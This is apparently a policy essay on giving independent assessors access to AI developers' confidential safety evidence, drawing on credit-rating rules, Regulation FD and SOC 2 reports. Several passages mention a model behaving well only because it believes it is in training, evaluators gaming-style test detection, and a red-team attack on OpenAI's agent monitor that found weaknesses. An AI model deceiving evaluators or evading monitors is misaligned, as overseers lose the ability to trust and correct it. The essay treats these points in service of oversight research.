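The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) gives the full text of the certification. The agency promises to use the websites solely to determine or monitor credit ratings and to keep the information confidential, under written policies that must guard against leaks and against employees trading on it.

Third, the agency promises that if it opens the files of ten or more issued securities in a calendar year, it will determine and maintain ratings for at least 10% of them. It must also state how many files it opened, and how many of those securities it rated, in the last year it used the websites. An agency that opened fewer than ten files in the previous year can certify that instead.

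The table shows how this would work for an agency that wants access in 2027.

| Securities whose files it opened in 2026 | Securities it rated | Share rated | Access in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0% | Yes, because it opened fewer than ten |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | No |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | Yes |

The agency in the third row would lose access for 2027. If it opened no files that year, it could apply again for 2028, because it would have opened fewer than ten the previous year. The minimum is presumably meant to stop agencies from browsing their competitors' deals for commercial intelligence.

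Rule 17g-5 gives the arranger no right to review or block a rival's rating. A separate rule, 17g-7, requires the agency to publish a form with each rating. On the form, the agency discloses whether anyone paid for the rating, what types of data it relied on, and any limits on its access to documents that would have better informed the rating. It also lists the five assumptions that would most affect the rating if they proved false, and illustrates the effect of each with examples.

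Such a form would have helped readers of METR's report on GPT-5. METR would have had to explain how its conclusions would change if OpenAI's most important answers about training were wrong. METR could often do this without revealing anything confidential.

Rule 17g-7 is limited because the form goes only to people who can see the rating. Agencies increasingly issue private ratings, which only the client or a few chosen investors receive. The SEC's staff believe that agencies face stronger pressure to inflate private ratings because outsiders cannot scrutinise them.

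### Access without many second opinions

The rule improved access. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013) quotes Kevin Duignan, then head of structured finance at the rating agency Fitch, saying agencies were "all getting the same information". Issuers and investors largely praised the rule too, though they disagreed about how to change it.

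There is much less evidence that agencies used the files to issue unsolicited ratings, which are ratings no arranger ordered. In December 2012 the SEC's staff sent Congress a report on conflicts of interest in structured finance. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered assigning agencies to deals, modifying the Rule 17g-5 programme, or changing how agencies are paid. The staff recommended a public discussion, and the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* for the resulting meeting devoted a whole panel to how well the rule encouraged unsolicited ratings. Officials would have had less reason to hold that panel if such ratings had been common.

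*SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*, a summary of the SEC's 2013 findings, notes that some agencies had begun to publish unsolicited comments on their rivals' ratings. Investors may have found these comments useful, but they do not count towards the 10% minimum. An agency that opened a file only to write a comment would also have broken its promise to use the websites solely for ratings, so the comments may have drawn on other sources. The SEC's 2025 report discusses transparency and conflicts of interest at length but does not mention unsolicited ratings of structured products in either section.

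None of this amounts to a count, but there are likely reasons for a shortfall. The arranger pays only the agency it hired. An unhired agency would have to analyse thousands of loans at its own expense and then keep the rating up to date for years. A grade lower than the hired agency's might also annoy an arranger that could have become a client.

An unsolicited rating may not be worth much to investors either. The SEC points out that the guidelines of many pension and investment funds require ratings from particular agencies, and often name the three largest. A low grade from a small agency might not stop such a fund from buying. Many deals also already have more than one rating. In the first half of 2024, the five agencies active in the main US market for asset-backed securities rated 276 deals a total of 477 times, about 1.7 times per deal. Most of the second ratings probably came from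 agencies the arranger had also hired. Such ratings are less independent, but they still reduce the demand for a third.

Rule 17g-5 may have had benefits that don't show up in a count of ratings. Arrangers may be less likely to give their chosen agency a flattering file when competing agencies can open it. The SEC also wanted to help newer agencies compete, and two smaller ones, KBRA and DBRS, rated about 20% and 13% of the same market by value in early 2024. However, those shares may reflect lower fees or expertise in unusual assets, and the SEC does not attribute them to the rule in its report.

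Credit rating agencies have had guaranteed access since 2010 but have apparently seldom used it. AI has almost the opposite problem. The Future of Life Institute and METR can afford to publish assessments that no developer has paid for, but they have no guaranteed access.

### Regulation FD and developers with listed shares

A publicly traded developer might object that securities law forbids it to tell one outsider what it has not told everyone. The relevant American rule is Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 because companies had been giving favoured analysts early news of their earnings. If a company intentionally gives important nonpublic information to a broker, an investment adviser, a fund or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must publish the information at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it must publish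 it promptly, normally within about a day.

The regulation allows confidential assessments because it does not apply to disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, or to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. It also exempted credit rating agencies by name until 2010, when Congress had that exemption removed. Agencies now generally rely on the exemption for recipients who agree to confidentiality.

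Of the four companies that took part in METR's assessment, Meta is listed in New York and Google belongs to Alphabet, which is also listed. If Google told an evaluator that a failed safety test would delay its next model by six months, investors would probably consider that important. But the regulation usually doesn't cover disclosures to a nonprofit evaluator that neither advises investors nor owns the shares. If a rater sells research to investors, a disclosure to it is exempt when covered by a confidentiality agreement.

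Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, but Alibaba reports to the SEC as a foreign private issuer and is therefore exempt from Regulation FD. The regulation would apply to a privately held developer once it registered its shares for public trading in the United States.

A listed developer therefore can't cite Regulation FD as a general reason to refuse access, but it does have a legitimate interest in when an assessor publishes. If a report will reveal the six-month delay, Alphabet would want to announce the news to all investors at the same moment, so it would need to know the date in advance. That justifies notice of publication, but not a right to approve the text. The assessor's staff must also avoid trading on what they have learned, since insider trading laws apply separately from Regulation FD.

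### Security reports and a published contact

Software companies have a simpler way to share confidential assessments. A business that plans to store its customers' records with a cloud provider usually asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the provider's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

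The provider typically asks the customer to accept a standard NDA, often by clicking on a web page, and then releases the full report. The provider can also commission a shorter version, called SOC 3, for the public. One audit can serve hundreds of readers without separate negotiations. AI developers know this procedure well, because Anthropic and OpenAI both offer SOC 2 reports to business customers.

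A safety rater could use such a report to find out whether a developer controls access to its systems, which the Future of Life Institute has struggled to judge from published documents. The report would not show what the developer's models can do, or whether the developer could keep a foreign intelligence service away from its model weights. The developer also chooses and pays the accountant. If the developer refuses to share the report, a rater cannot take its business elsewhere as a customer could.

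The other precedent, security.txt, solves the small problem of whom to contact. Security researchers who found a flaw in a website often did not know where to report it, and a message to the general enquiries address might go unread. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, set out a format for a short text file that a company places at a fixed location on its website. The file must contain a contact and an expiry date, and it can link to the company's policy on handling reports.

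The expiry date is clever because an expired file shows outsiders that nobody has been maintaining it. A developer could publish a contact for assessors in the same way at almost no cost. This would be more useful than the general contact California requires, which may not reach anyone with the authority to release a test log. But security.txt does not oblige anyone to reply either.

### What carries over to AI

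A developer could copy much of Rule 17g-5 without waiting for a law. The easiest part to copy is letting other qualified assessors read what one assessor receives. For example, OpenAI has already written answers to METR's assurance checklist, and it could show them to other evaluators who signed the same confidentiality promise. This would take little extra work beyond tracking who had signed.

The list of pending ratings would also help, because a company could no longer withdraw from an assessment unnoticed, which the terms of METR's four-company pilot allowed. Only registered agencies can see the credit agencies' list, but an AI version could be public unless naming a company would reveal an unreleased model.

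The 10% minimum fits less well because there are only a few leading AI developers, and an assessor may need to read several files before it knows which one deserves a report. Requiring assessors to publish some result from each period of access would serve the same purpose. Results that fall short of a full grade would have to count, or assessors might be pressured to publish grades that their evidence could not support.

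Other features need a regulator. A developer that decided which assessors qualify could exclude its critics. The SEC decides which credit rating agencies qualify and can act against those that break its rules. In September 2024 it settled cases against six of the ten registered agencies for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. An AI developer that caught an assessor leaking could sue for breach of contract, but it could not take away the assessor's licence. California's planned registry of AI auditors might eventually provide an independent list of qualified bodies.

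The SEC's rule also depends on the arranger's need for a rating. Many investors won't buy an unrated bond, so an arranger accepts the rule's conditions to get its bond rated. But in most places a developer can release a model without any outside assessment, so it can decline one if the conditions seem too onerous.

Finally, credit rating agencies assess a fairly standard product. Files on mortgage bonds contain similar kinds of information, every agency judges the same risk of default, and repayments later show which agency was right. AI assessors ask more varied questions. The records that METR uses to judge whether agents could escape their developer's control would be of little use to a biologist judging whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. The biologist might also need a helpful-only variant of the model, which no developer would post on a shared website. A leak of the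 biologist's results could do far more harm than a leak of loan records, so a developer would have good reason to show them to fewer people, on its own premises, even if it opened the rest of its file to every qualified rater.

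## Why the lack of a published process limits independent assessment

A credit rating agency that wants to read the file on a mortgage bond rated by a rival can look up who qualifies for access, what to sign and where to send it. If AI developers have no published process like this, a rater that wants to read a developer's internal test logs must first find out whether anyone at the company will consider the request. An outsider can at least partly check whether such a process has been published.

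### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

An assessor would hope to find a named contact, a request form, a rule on who is eligible, standard terms, and a time limit for the reply on a developer's website. The table shows which of these appeared in December 2026 on some of the pages where Anthropic and OpenAI describe their work with outsiders.

| For assessors seeking nonpublic information | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI |
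|---|---|---|---|
| Named contact | Not found | Not found | Not checked |
| Request form | Not found | Not found | Not checked |
| Eligibility rule | General requirements only | General requirements only | Not checked |
| Standard terms | Outline of three tiers; no full contract found | Principles and contract excerpts; no full contract found | Not checked |
| Time limit for a reply | Not found | Not found | Not checked |

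Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more than the table covers, so a page that was not found may still exist. The EU's Code of Practice also requires them to publish criteria for access to released models, and California law requires them to publish a public contact, but neither requirement entitles an assessor to a test log or a record of why managers approved a release.

Searches like this sometimes miss published disclosures. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed about outside testing for his blog, AI Lab Watch. He at first missed Google DeepMind's outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google had described them in a technical report. He added them after a reader pointed them out.

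For a newcomer, the more useful material is Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists what evaluators need. They need expertise, including knowledge of how a test can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it believes it is in training. They also need independence, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports and they can dispute the redactions in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights, and their access is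 much like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier so far, and it is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

An organisation can learn from this what each tier offers, but apparently not how to apply for one. OpenAI's 2025 account of its terms and its 2026 playbook also seem to leave out how to apply.

### Programmes that look similar

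Both companies accept applications from strangers, but for other purposes. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program* describes free credits for AI safety researchers to use Claude. The credits cover only the standard models, and recipients must still follow Anthropic's usage policy. A researcher who sends Claude hundreds of questions about nerve agents to test whether it refuses could therefore face the same enforcement as someone who wants the answers.

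The early-access programme that OpenAI announced in December 2024 offered researchers an unreleased model, but not the company's own test results for it.

OpenAI also recruits experts and research institutions to a Red Teaming Network, whose members help it look for dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI describes the network as a complement to outside audits, which seems right, because members help OpenAI answer its own questions about a model, whereas an auditor puts questions to OpenAI. Outsiders also supply information to OpenAI through its Safety Bug Bounty.

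Customers have separate ways to get access and information. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide for programmes in which customers can apply to use models or features that are not available to others. Customers can also get security reports through a trust portal, a web page where a company shares such documents. These arrangements help a business decide whether to buy a product, or let it do more with one it has bought.

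A rater could join all of these programmes and still not know whether a developer's managers had overruled its safety staff before a release.

### Contracts that outsiders rarely see

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment across the industry at the turn of 2026 and found that developers and evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Regulators and the public rarely saw the terms, including what the evaluator could examine and what it could publish.

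Researchers who have described confidential disclosure contracts relied on their own experience where they could not cite published work. Several of them work for METR or Apollo Research, which have signed such contracts, so they are in a good position to know. But readers cannot check their account against the contracts, which remain secret.

Evaluators usually had at most a few weeks, and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Some developers changed a model in the middle of a test. Others switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator. A contract could require notice of such changes, but an organisation negotiating its first contract might not know to ask for it. It also can't read the contracts of evaluators that have already run into these problems.

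Practice also varied between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had continuing relationships with evaluators. Google DeepMind used outside testers but usually did not name them, so it was unclear whether the testers were free to discuss the work. Meta and xAI worked with outsiders less consistently. Brundage and colleagues did not describe Microsoft's arrangements in this part of the survey.

They also estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety testing of the most advanced models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. A developer could know everyone in the field, which helps explain why nobody had felt much need for a published process.

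Anthropic and OpenAI have since published outlines of their terms, and six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

### How access lapsed after 2023

Access under private arrangements can also lapse without outsiders noticing. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. A year later, many people working on AI safety assumed that METR still saw new models before release. AI Lab Watch concluded from public information that METR appeared to have had no special access since those tests. AI Lab Watch found only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK government's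 institute a model that still had its safety training.

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later that year. As far as AI Lab Watch could tell, OpenAI never gave any, beyond mentioning that it had shared GPT-4 with METR. Microsoft said it was "building out" its capacity for outside testing.

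Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support, but did not explain why. A commenter who seemed to have worked on the tests from METR's side attributed this to Anthropic rebuilding the systems that ran its models, and to both organisations growing so fast that their points of contact kept changing. The commenter was fairly sure, but not certain, that an NDA allowed even this much to be public.

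A permanent address for assessors would not have kept Anthropic's servers running. It would have solved the other problem at almost no cost.

### What a rater can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, nearly all of them will, so outsiders should then treat silence as bad news.

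Suppose AI companies' safety practices range in quality from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If no company disclosed anything, a rater could only give each one the average, 0.5. Every company better than 0.5 would then gain by proving its quality. The rater would know that the remaining companies averaged 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. This would continue until only the worst company had no reason to disclose, and the rater could safely give any silent company a 0.

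In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that this reasoning breaks down if disclosure has a cost. The cost, c, covers such things as lawyers' fees, engineers' time and the risk of a leak, measured in the same units as the grade. A company of quality q ends up with q − c if it discloses. If every company below some threshold t stays silent, their average quality is t/2, and the rater gives each of them that grade. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c. Companies below 2c stay silent, and the rater grades them c. (If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.)

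| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that stay silent | Those below 0.4, or 40% | Those below 0.1, or 10% |
| Grade for a silent company | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Result for a company of quality 0.35 | Stays silent, graded 0.2 | Discloses, graded 0.35 |
| Result for a company of quality 0.02 | Stays silent, graded 0.2 | Stays silent, graded 0.05 |
| Average grading error across all companies | 0.04 | 0.0025 |

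When the cost of disclosure is 0.2, a company of quality 0.35 could prove that it deserves a better grade, but it would have only 0.15 left after the cost, so it stays silent and accepts a grade of 0.2. The company of quality 0.02 receives the same grade, which is far above its quality. Reducing the cost to a quarter reduces the average error to a sixteenth, because fewer companies stay silent and the rater misjudges those that do by less.

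A published process would lower the cost c because the two sides would not have to negotiate every agreement from scratch. It would do less to reduce the risk of leaks, which may be the larger part of that cost for a leading developer. The figures in the table therefore show the direction of the effect but cannot be used to estimate its size in AI.

The model also assumes that the rater knows every silent company could have disclosed information. But outsiders often do not know whether an AI developer refused a request, never received one, or had no test results to share. A published process would solve part of this problem, because a company could no longer plausibly claim that outsiders did not know how to request information.

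Some of the model's other assumptions don't hold either, and no disclosure form could change that. The model assumes that a company can prove its quality, but METR had to take OpenAI's answers about GPT-5's training on trust. It also assumes that a company knows its own quality, but Anthropic first gave METR a mistaken answer about how it had trained Claude Opus 4. Finally, it assumes that every company loses the same amount by disclosing. A developer with unusually good security may lose more by describing it, in which case some of the best companies would stay silent.

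Companies must also care about the grade. Four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 did not answer its survey, so they apparently did not think a better grade was worth the effort.

### Developers choose assessors they know

If a developer grants access by invitation, the organisations it already knows have a large advantage. In a report carried by NDTV, Reuters noted experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

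New assessors sometimes gain access. In 2024 someone from SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, wrote in an online discussion that it would like to test models before their release, and supposed that it was up to each developer to arrange this. OpenAI has since listed SecureBio's virology test among the outside evaluations it supports, and in October 2026 SecureBio was in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. Another biosecurity group seeking similar access would not know whom SecureBio approached or how long it waited.

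Developers have sound reasons to prefer assessors who have already kept their information confidential. But assessors who have worked together for years may overlook the same problems, and a developer is unlikely to invite a group known for harsh reports. Since no published rule explains the choice, readers cannot tell whether a missing assessor was unqualified or the developer simply did not want it involved.

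Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture also raises a question about funding. Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

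Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. It is very large and may not depend on Anthropic's fees, so it could still meet Anthropic's independence requirement. But a rival evaluator could not easily have disputed whether it did when Anthropic announced its choice, because Anthropic's update on what evaluators need came almost four weeks later.

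### Readers cannot compare the results

The terms of access affect what an evaluator finds. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test of a model's hacking ability. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have found the model noticeably less capable.

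Suppose one developer gives its evaluator five days with the ordinary version of a model, and another gives its evaluator four weeks with a helpful-only variant. The first evaluator finds two serious failures and the second finds nine. The second developer may have allowed a better search, but a reader who sees only those numbers will probably think the first model is safer. If both evaluators had worked under the same published terms, or had at least been free to disclose the terms they worked under, the reader could have accounted for the difference.

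Publication rights matter just as much when the findings are favourable. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish because it is in the lowest tier. If its review is reassuring, readers should give it somewhat less weight than the same review from an evaluator whose publication Anthropic could not block. They can make that adjustment only because Anthropic disclosed how its tiers work.

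Common contract terms would not make all results comparable. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators also use different scoring rules and have different ideas of what counts as a dangerous ability. Evaluators can argue openly about those scientific disagreements, but not about differences hidden in confidential contracts.

### Assessors depend on goodwill

An evaluator that wants to test a company's next model has to stay on good terms with that company. Brundage and colleagues warn that this implicitly pressures evaluators to avoid or soften findings that could jeopardize their future access. Someone at METR wrote in an online discussion that developers' willingness to share access and information limited evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise did.

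SecureBio's position shows how the pressure can arise without anyone intending it. Anthropic said publicly that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. Starting small and expanding if the project goes well is sensible, but it means SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work on biological weapons while Anthropic decides whether to expand SecureBio's role. There is no sign that this has affected the review. But if Anthropic had published what an evaluator must do to move up a tier, SecureBio could cite that rule if it were refused after a harsh review.

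Terms that depend on a company's goodwill can also change quickly. In October 2026, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open during the talks. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The change was welcome, but a company under less public scrutiny could reverse it just as quickly, and outsiders might not hear about it.

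METR can push back to some extent. The day before Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or access limits. A prominent evaluator can make such demands in public and still expect developers to reply, but a three-person group seeking its first contract would probably accept whatever terms it was offered.

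### Nobody sees the refusals

METR's assessment of four companies let any of them withdraw without the public knowing, but a developer is probably much more likely to ignore an assessor's request than to withdraw partway through. The assessor then has little reason to complain publicly, because it may want to ask again, and the developer has even less reason to mention the request.

Suppose six organisations ask a developer for the logs of the same safety test, and it agrees to show them to one. The public reads that an independent evaluator has examined the logs, but not that the developer refused five others. If people knew about the refusals, a journalist could ask why the developer turned those five down, or whether the sixth had accepted conditions that they had rejected. The developer may have had good reasons. For example, two of the five might have had poor security, and the others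 might have wanted more staff time than the developer could spare.

Hidden refusals also disadvantage a developer that grants most reasonable requests. It cannot easily demonstrate that it does so, because nobody can compare its record with that of a company that ignores every request.

Legislators may most need to know how often developers refuse assessors access, and why, because the case for a legal right of access depends partly on the answer. Without a record of requests, neither those who claim that voluntary access works nor those who claim it doesn't can support their view with figures.

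### Whether private deals get deeper access

Defenders of private arrangements can point to what those arrangements have achieved. METR's staff work inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

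A standard procedure probably wouldn't have produced either result, because a lawyer who drafts rules for all applicants has to plan for the least trustworthy one. If Anthropic had to offer everyone what it offers METR, it would probably offer METR much less. Flexibility also helped after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI invited the investigators back to study fuller records. In finance, fixed rules seem to have produced few unsolicited ratings.

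A company can privately agree to give some evaluators deeper access and still publish whom to ask and when it will answer. Publishing this would not reveal any trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disclosed its three tiers of access while giving METR the deepest access of any evaluator and keeping the others at lower levels.

According to UA.News, Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison supports a published process more than private deals, because bank inspectors get their deep access under public law and the bank does not choose them.

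Employees may still treat a published minimum as a maximum. An engineer who would once have helped a researcher informally may tell her to fill in the form, and the person who reads it may refuse her request. A company could reduce this risk by stating that the process does not limit what staff may agree to separately, though cautious staff might still use it as an excuse not to help.

Handling requests would also take time. Helping an evaluator use an unreleased model can occupy scarce engineers, as Anthropic found with METR in 2023. A developer that can manage three requests might receive forty and have to refuse the rest. Reading the applications properly might take a few employees several days, but Anthropic and OpenAI already do similar work when they review bug reports and applications for research credits.

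## What a published process would contain

An assessor who wants to see a developer's private test records has to find the right person, show that she is trustworthy, accept confidentiality terms, examine the evidence and publish her conclusions. If the developer refuses, she needs somewhere to appeal. A developer could set out rules for all of this in a few pages and borrow much of the content from existing proposals by evaluators, academics and security specialists. Those proposals differ in places, most sharply on how closely a developer may watch an assessor at work.

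### A contact and a form

The published process should name a contact who has the authority to obtain a test log, and the listing should have an expiry date, as a security.txt file does. It should also include a form with fields for the question, the public claim it concerns, the model version, the least revealing evidence that would answer the question, and the planned publication date.

It should also have a space for the purpose of the assessment. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists three functions that the Frontier Model Forum has identified for outside assessments: confirming that a developer's own tests were sound, applying independent methods, and adding to the developer's testing capacity. An assessor confirming the developer's tests needs the records of those tests, whereas one applying her own methods needs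 the model.

The paper comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. When Hurel and colleagues published the paper in May 2026, they knew of no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. They named the Frontier Model Forum and the newly founded AI Evaluator Forum among the places where developers and evaluators could agree on one.

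Identifying the model version is hard because a developer may test one version and release another, and an exact description could reveal how it built them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier. The identifiers would disclose nothing about the design but would let an assessor see whether two documents concerned the same version. She would still have to trust whoever assigned the identifiers.

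The developer should also commit to a deadline. Twenty business days would be enough to decide on most requests, though perhaps not to gather all the evidence. The EU's Code of Practice gives that period as an example for a public call for evaluators.

Some developers will worry about the number of requests. Suppose forty arrive in a year, and thirty of them concern the same ten facts. If the developer shows each answer to every qualified assessor who asks for it, it has to write only twenty answers. It could also limit the most demanding kinds of access to, say, three visits a year, as long as it publishes the limit and how it chooses among applicants. Otherwise a rejected applicant can't tell whether the visits had really run out.

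### Eligibility and conflicts of interest

The requirements for an assessor should depend on what she wants to see. Hurel and colleagues rated different kinds of access for risks such as model theft and accidental exposure. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. They rate querying the model and reading test data and results as the lowest risk overall, but rate the risk of accidentally exposing test results as high, because a leaked report could show attackers where a model is weak. The ratings are expert judgments, which the paper describes as indicative.

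These ratings suggest that a rater who wants to read a test log needs safe storage more than a background check. A three-person group that cannot pass a full security assessment could still read the log on the developer's premises without keeping a copy. Someone who wants to fine-tune an unreleased model should have to meet much stricter conditions.

Preferably, an outside body would decide who qualifies, so that a developer cannot exclude its critics. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with certificates at several levels and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

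An assessor's employees may not want to offend a developer they hope to work for, and cooling-off periods address that problem. Assessors may also avoid giving offense because they hope for further access. A developer could reduce that pressure by granting eligibility for a fixed term. If an assessor qualifies for two years and can lose that status only by breaking a written rule, a harsh report in the first year does not endanger access in the second. The pressure returns when the assessor has to reapply, so it would be better for an outside accreditor to decide eligibility than even a well-meaning developer.

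### Standard confidentiality terms

Every assessor should sign the same terms, as credit rating agencies do with the certification under Rule 17g-5. The most important term is the definition of "confidential", which should cover the evidence the developer provides but not the assessor's conclusions.

Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses that require the assessor to destroy data after use, report security breaches and give up access on a fixed date. The assessor would also have to report any dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours of discovering it, so that the developer can respond before others find out. Their list includes "IP non-compete clauses", which need careful drafting. A developer can reasonably forbid an assessor from using what she has learned to build a rival model, but forbidding her from assessing a rival's model would make her more dependent on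 the developer's goodwill.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and timelines, and training in handling sensitive material. They warn that these safeguards should not weaken whistleblower protections. The standard terms should therefore state that an assessor may report suspected crimes and serious dangers to the authorities.

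Even a well-drafted contract cannot reverse a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. A leak of which version Meta's testers had used would have done far less harm, so developers should not treat every request like a request for the weights.

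### Five forms of disclosure

A developer can answer the same question in several ways. The table ranks them from the least to the most revealing.

| Form | What it reveals | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | One fact, in words the developer chose | That a named officer vouches for the fact and is answerable for it |
| Written answers | Details, qualifications and replies to follow-up questions | That the developer's account is consistent |
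| Interview | What an employee knows, including things the company had not planned to disclose | Whether someone who did the work agrees with the official account |
| Supervised reading | Original test logs or approval records, which the assessor may not copy | What the records contain, though not that they are complete |
| On-site or secured-device access | Files that the assessor finds for herself, and sometimes the model | What she can find or reproduce without relying on the developer's selection |

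A secured device is a computer that the developer has set up so that the assessor can work on its files but cannot copy them or send them elsewhere.

The ranking is approximate, since an interview with an engineer who joined after the tests would be weaker evidence than a careful written answer. Written answers are better than a signed statement mainly because the assessor can ask again, as METR did with its assurance checklist for Claude Opus 4.

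Hurel and colleagues think evaluators should request only the access each evaluation needs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of their work as issues emerge. A developer could accept both principles and still refuse every follow-up request by citing the need to limit access. The Hugging Face investigation is a good reason to let assessors make follow-up requests.

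A workable compromise is to start with the least revealing form of disclosure that could settle the question and to guarantee one round of follow-up questions. The assessor could then move to a more revealing form if the answer would change her published conclusion and she had no other way to check it.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The two proposals use scales with confusingly similar names. Hurel and colleagues adopt three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The accompanying information also increases, from basic documentation at AL1 to training data and internal test findings at AL3.

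Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit offers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
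| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and coverage of the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. An evaluator might examine a model's weights at AL3 and still have to take the developer's word that those weights belong to the model on sale.

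The RUSI framework, by Hurel and colleagues, covers models, training and test data, and computing systems, but not the governance records and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues include. Hurel and colleagues do not try to define "sufficient access", a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice whose meaning is disputed. They focus on the harm that access could do, while Brundage and colleagues focus on how much an outsider needs to know before vouching for a company.

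Each emphasis suits some of those involved. Google, which supported the RUSI project, has models to protect, and several of Brundage's co-authors belong to organisations that would get more work if auditing grew. But both concerns are legitimate, and a developer can use both scales. The assurance the assessor wants to offer should determine how much evidence she sees, and the security risk should determine where and on what equipment she sees it.

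### The assessor's secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* formally defines the conflict between two parties that both have secrets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires from the developer. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_D what the developer requires from the evaluator. If P_D and R_E overlap, the parties have a privacy problem. If P_E and R_D also overlap, the parties have a mutual privacy problem.

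A request to test a helpful-only variant usually raises confidentiality concerns on both sides. The evaluator needs access to a model that the developer wants to guard. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is not misusing it, and the easiest way to check is to read her queries, which contain her unpublished test questions.

Even the scoring method may need to stay secret. Suppose an evaluator grades a safety filter only on the share of dangerous requests it blocks. A developer that knows this can score 100% by blocking every request, including harmless ones. The paper compares this problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised an official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and then turned on the full emission controls. An AI developer would not need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when an outside test is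 happening and still controls the model.

The proposals conflict most directly over logging. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in queries. Those logs would contain the evaluator's questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what those customers type, but *Ensuring mutual privacy* says it is unclear whether evaluators receive this or could verify it.

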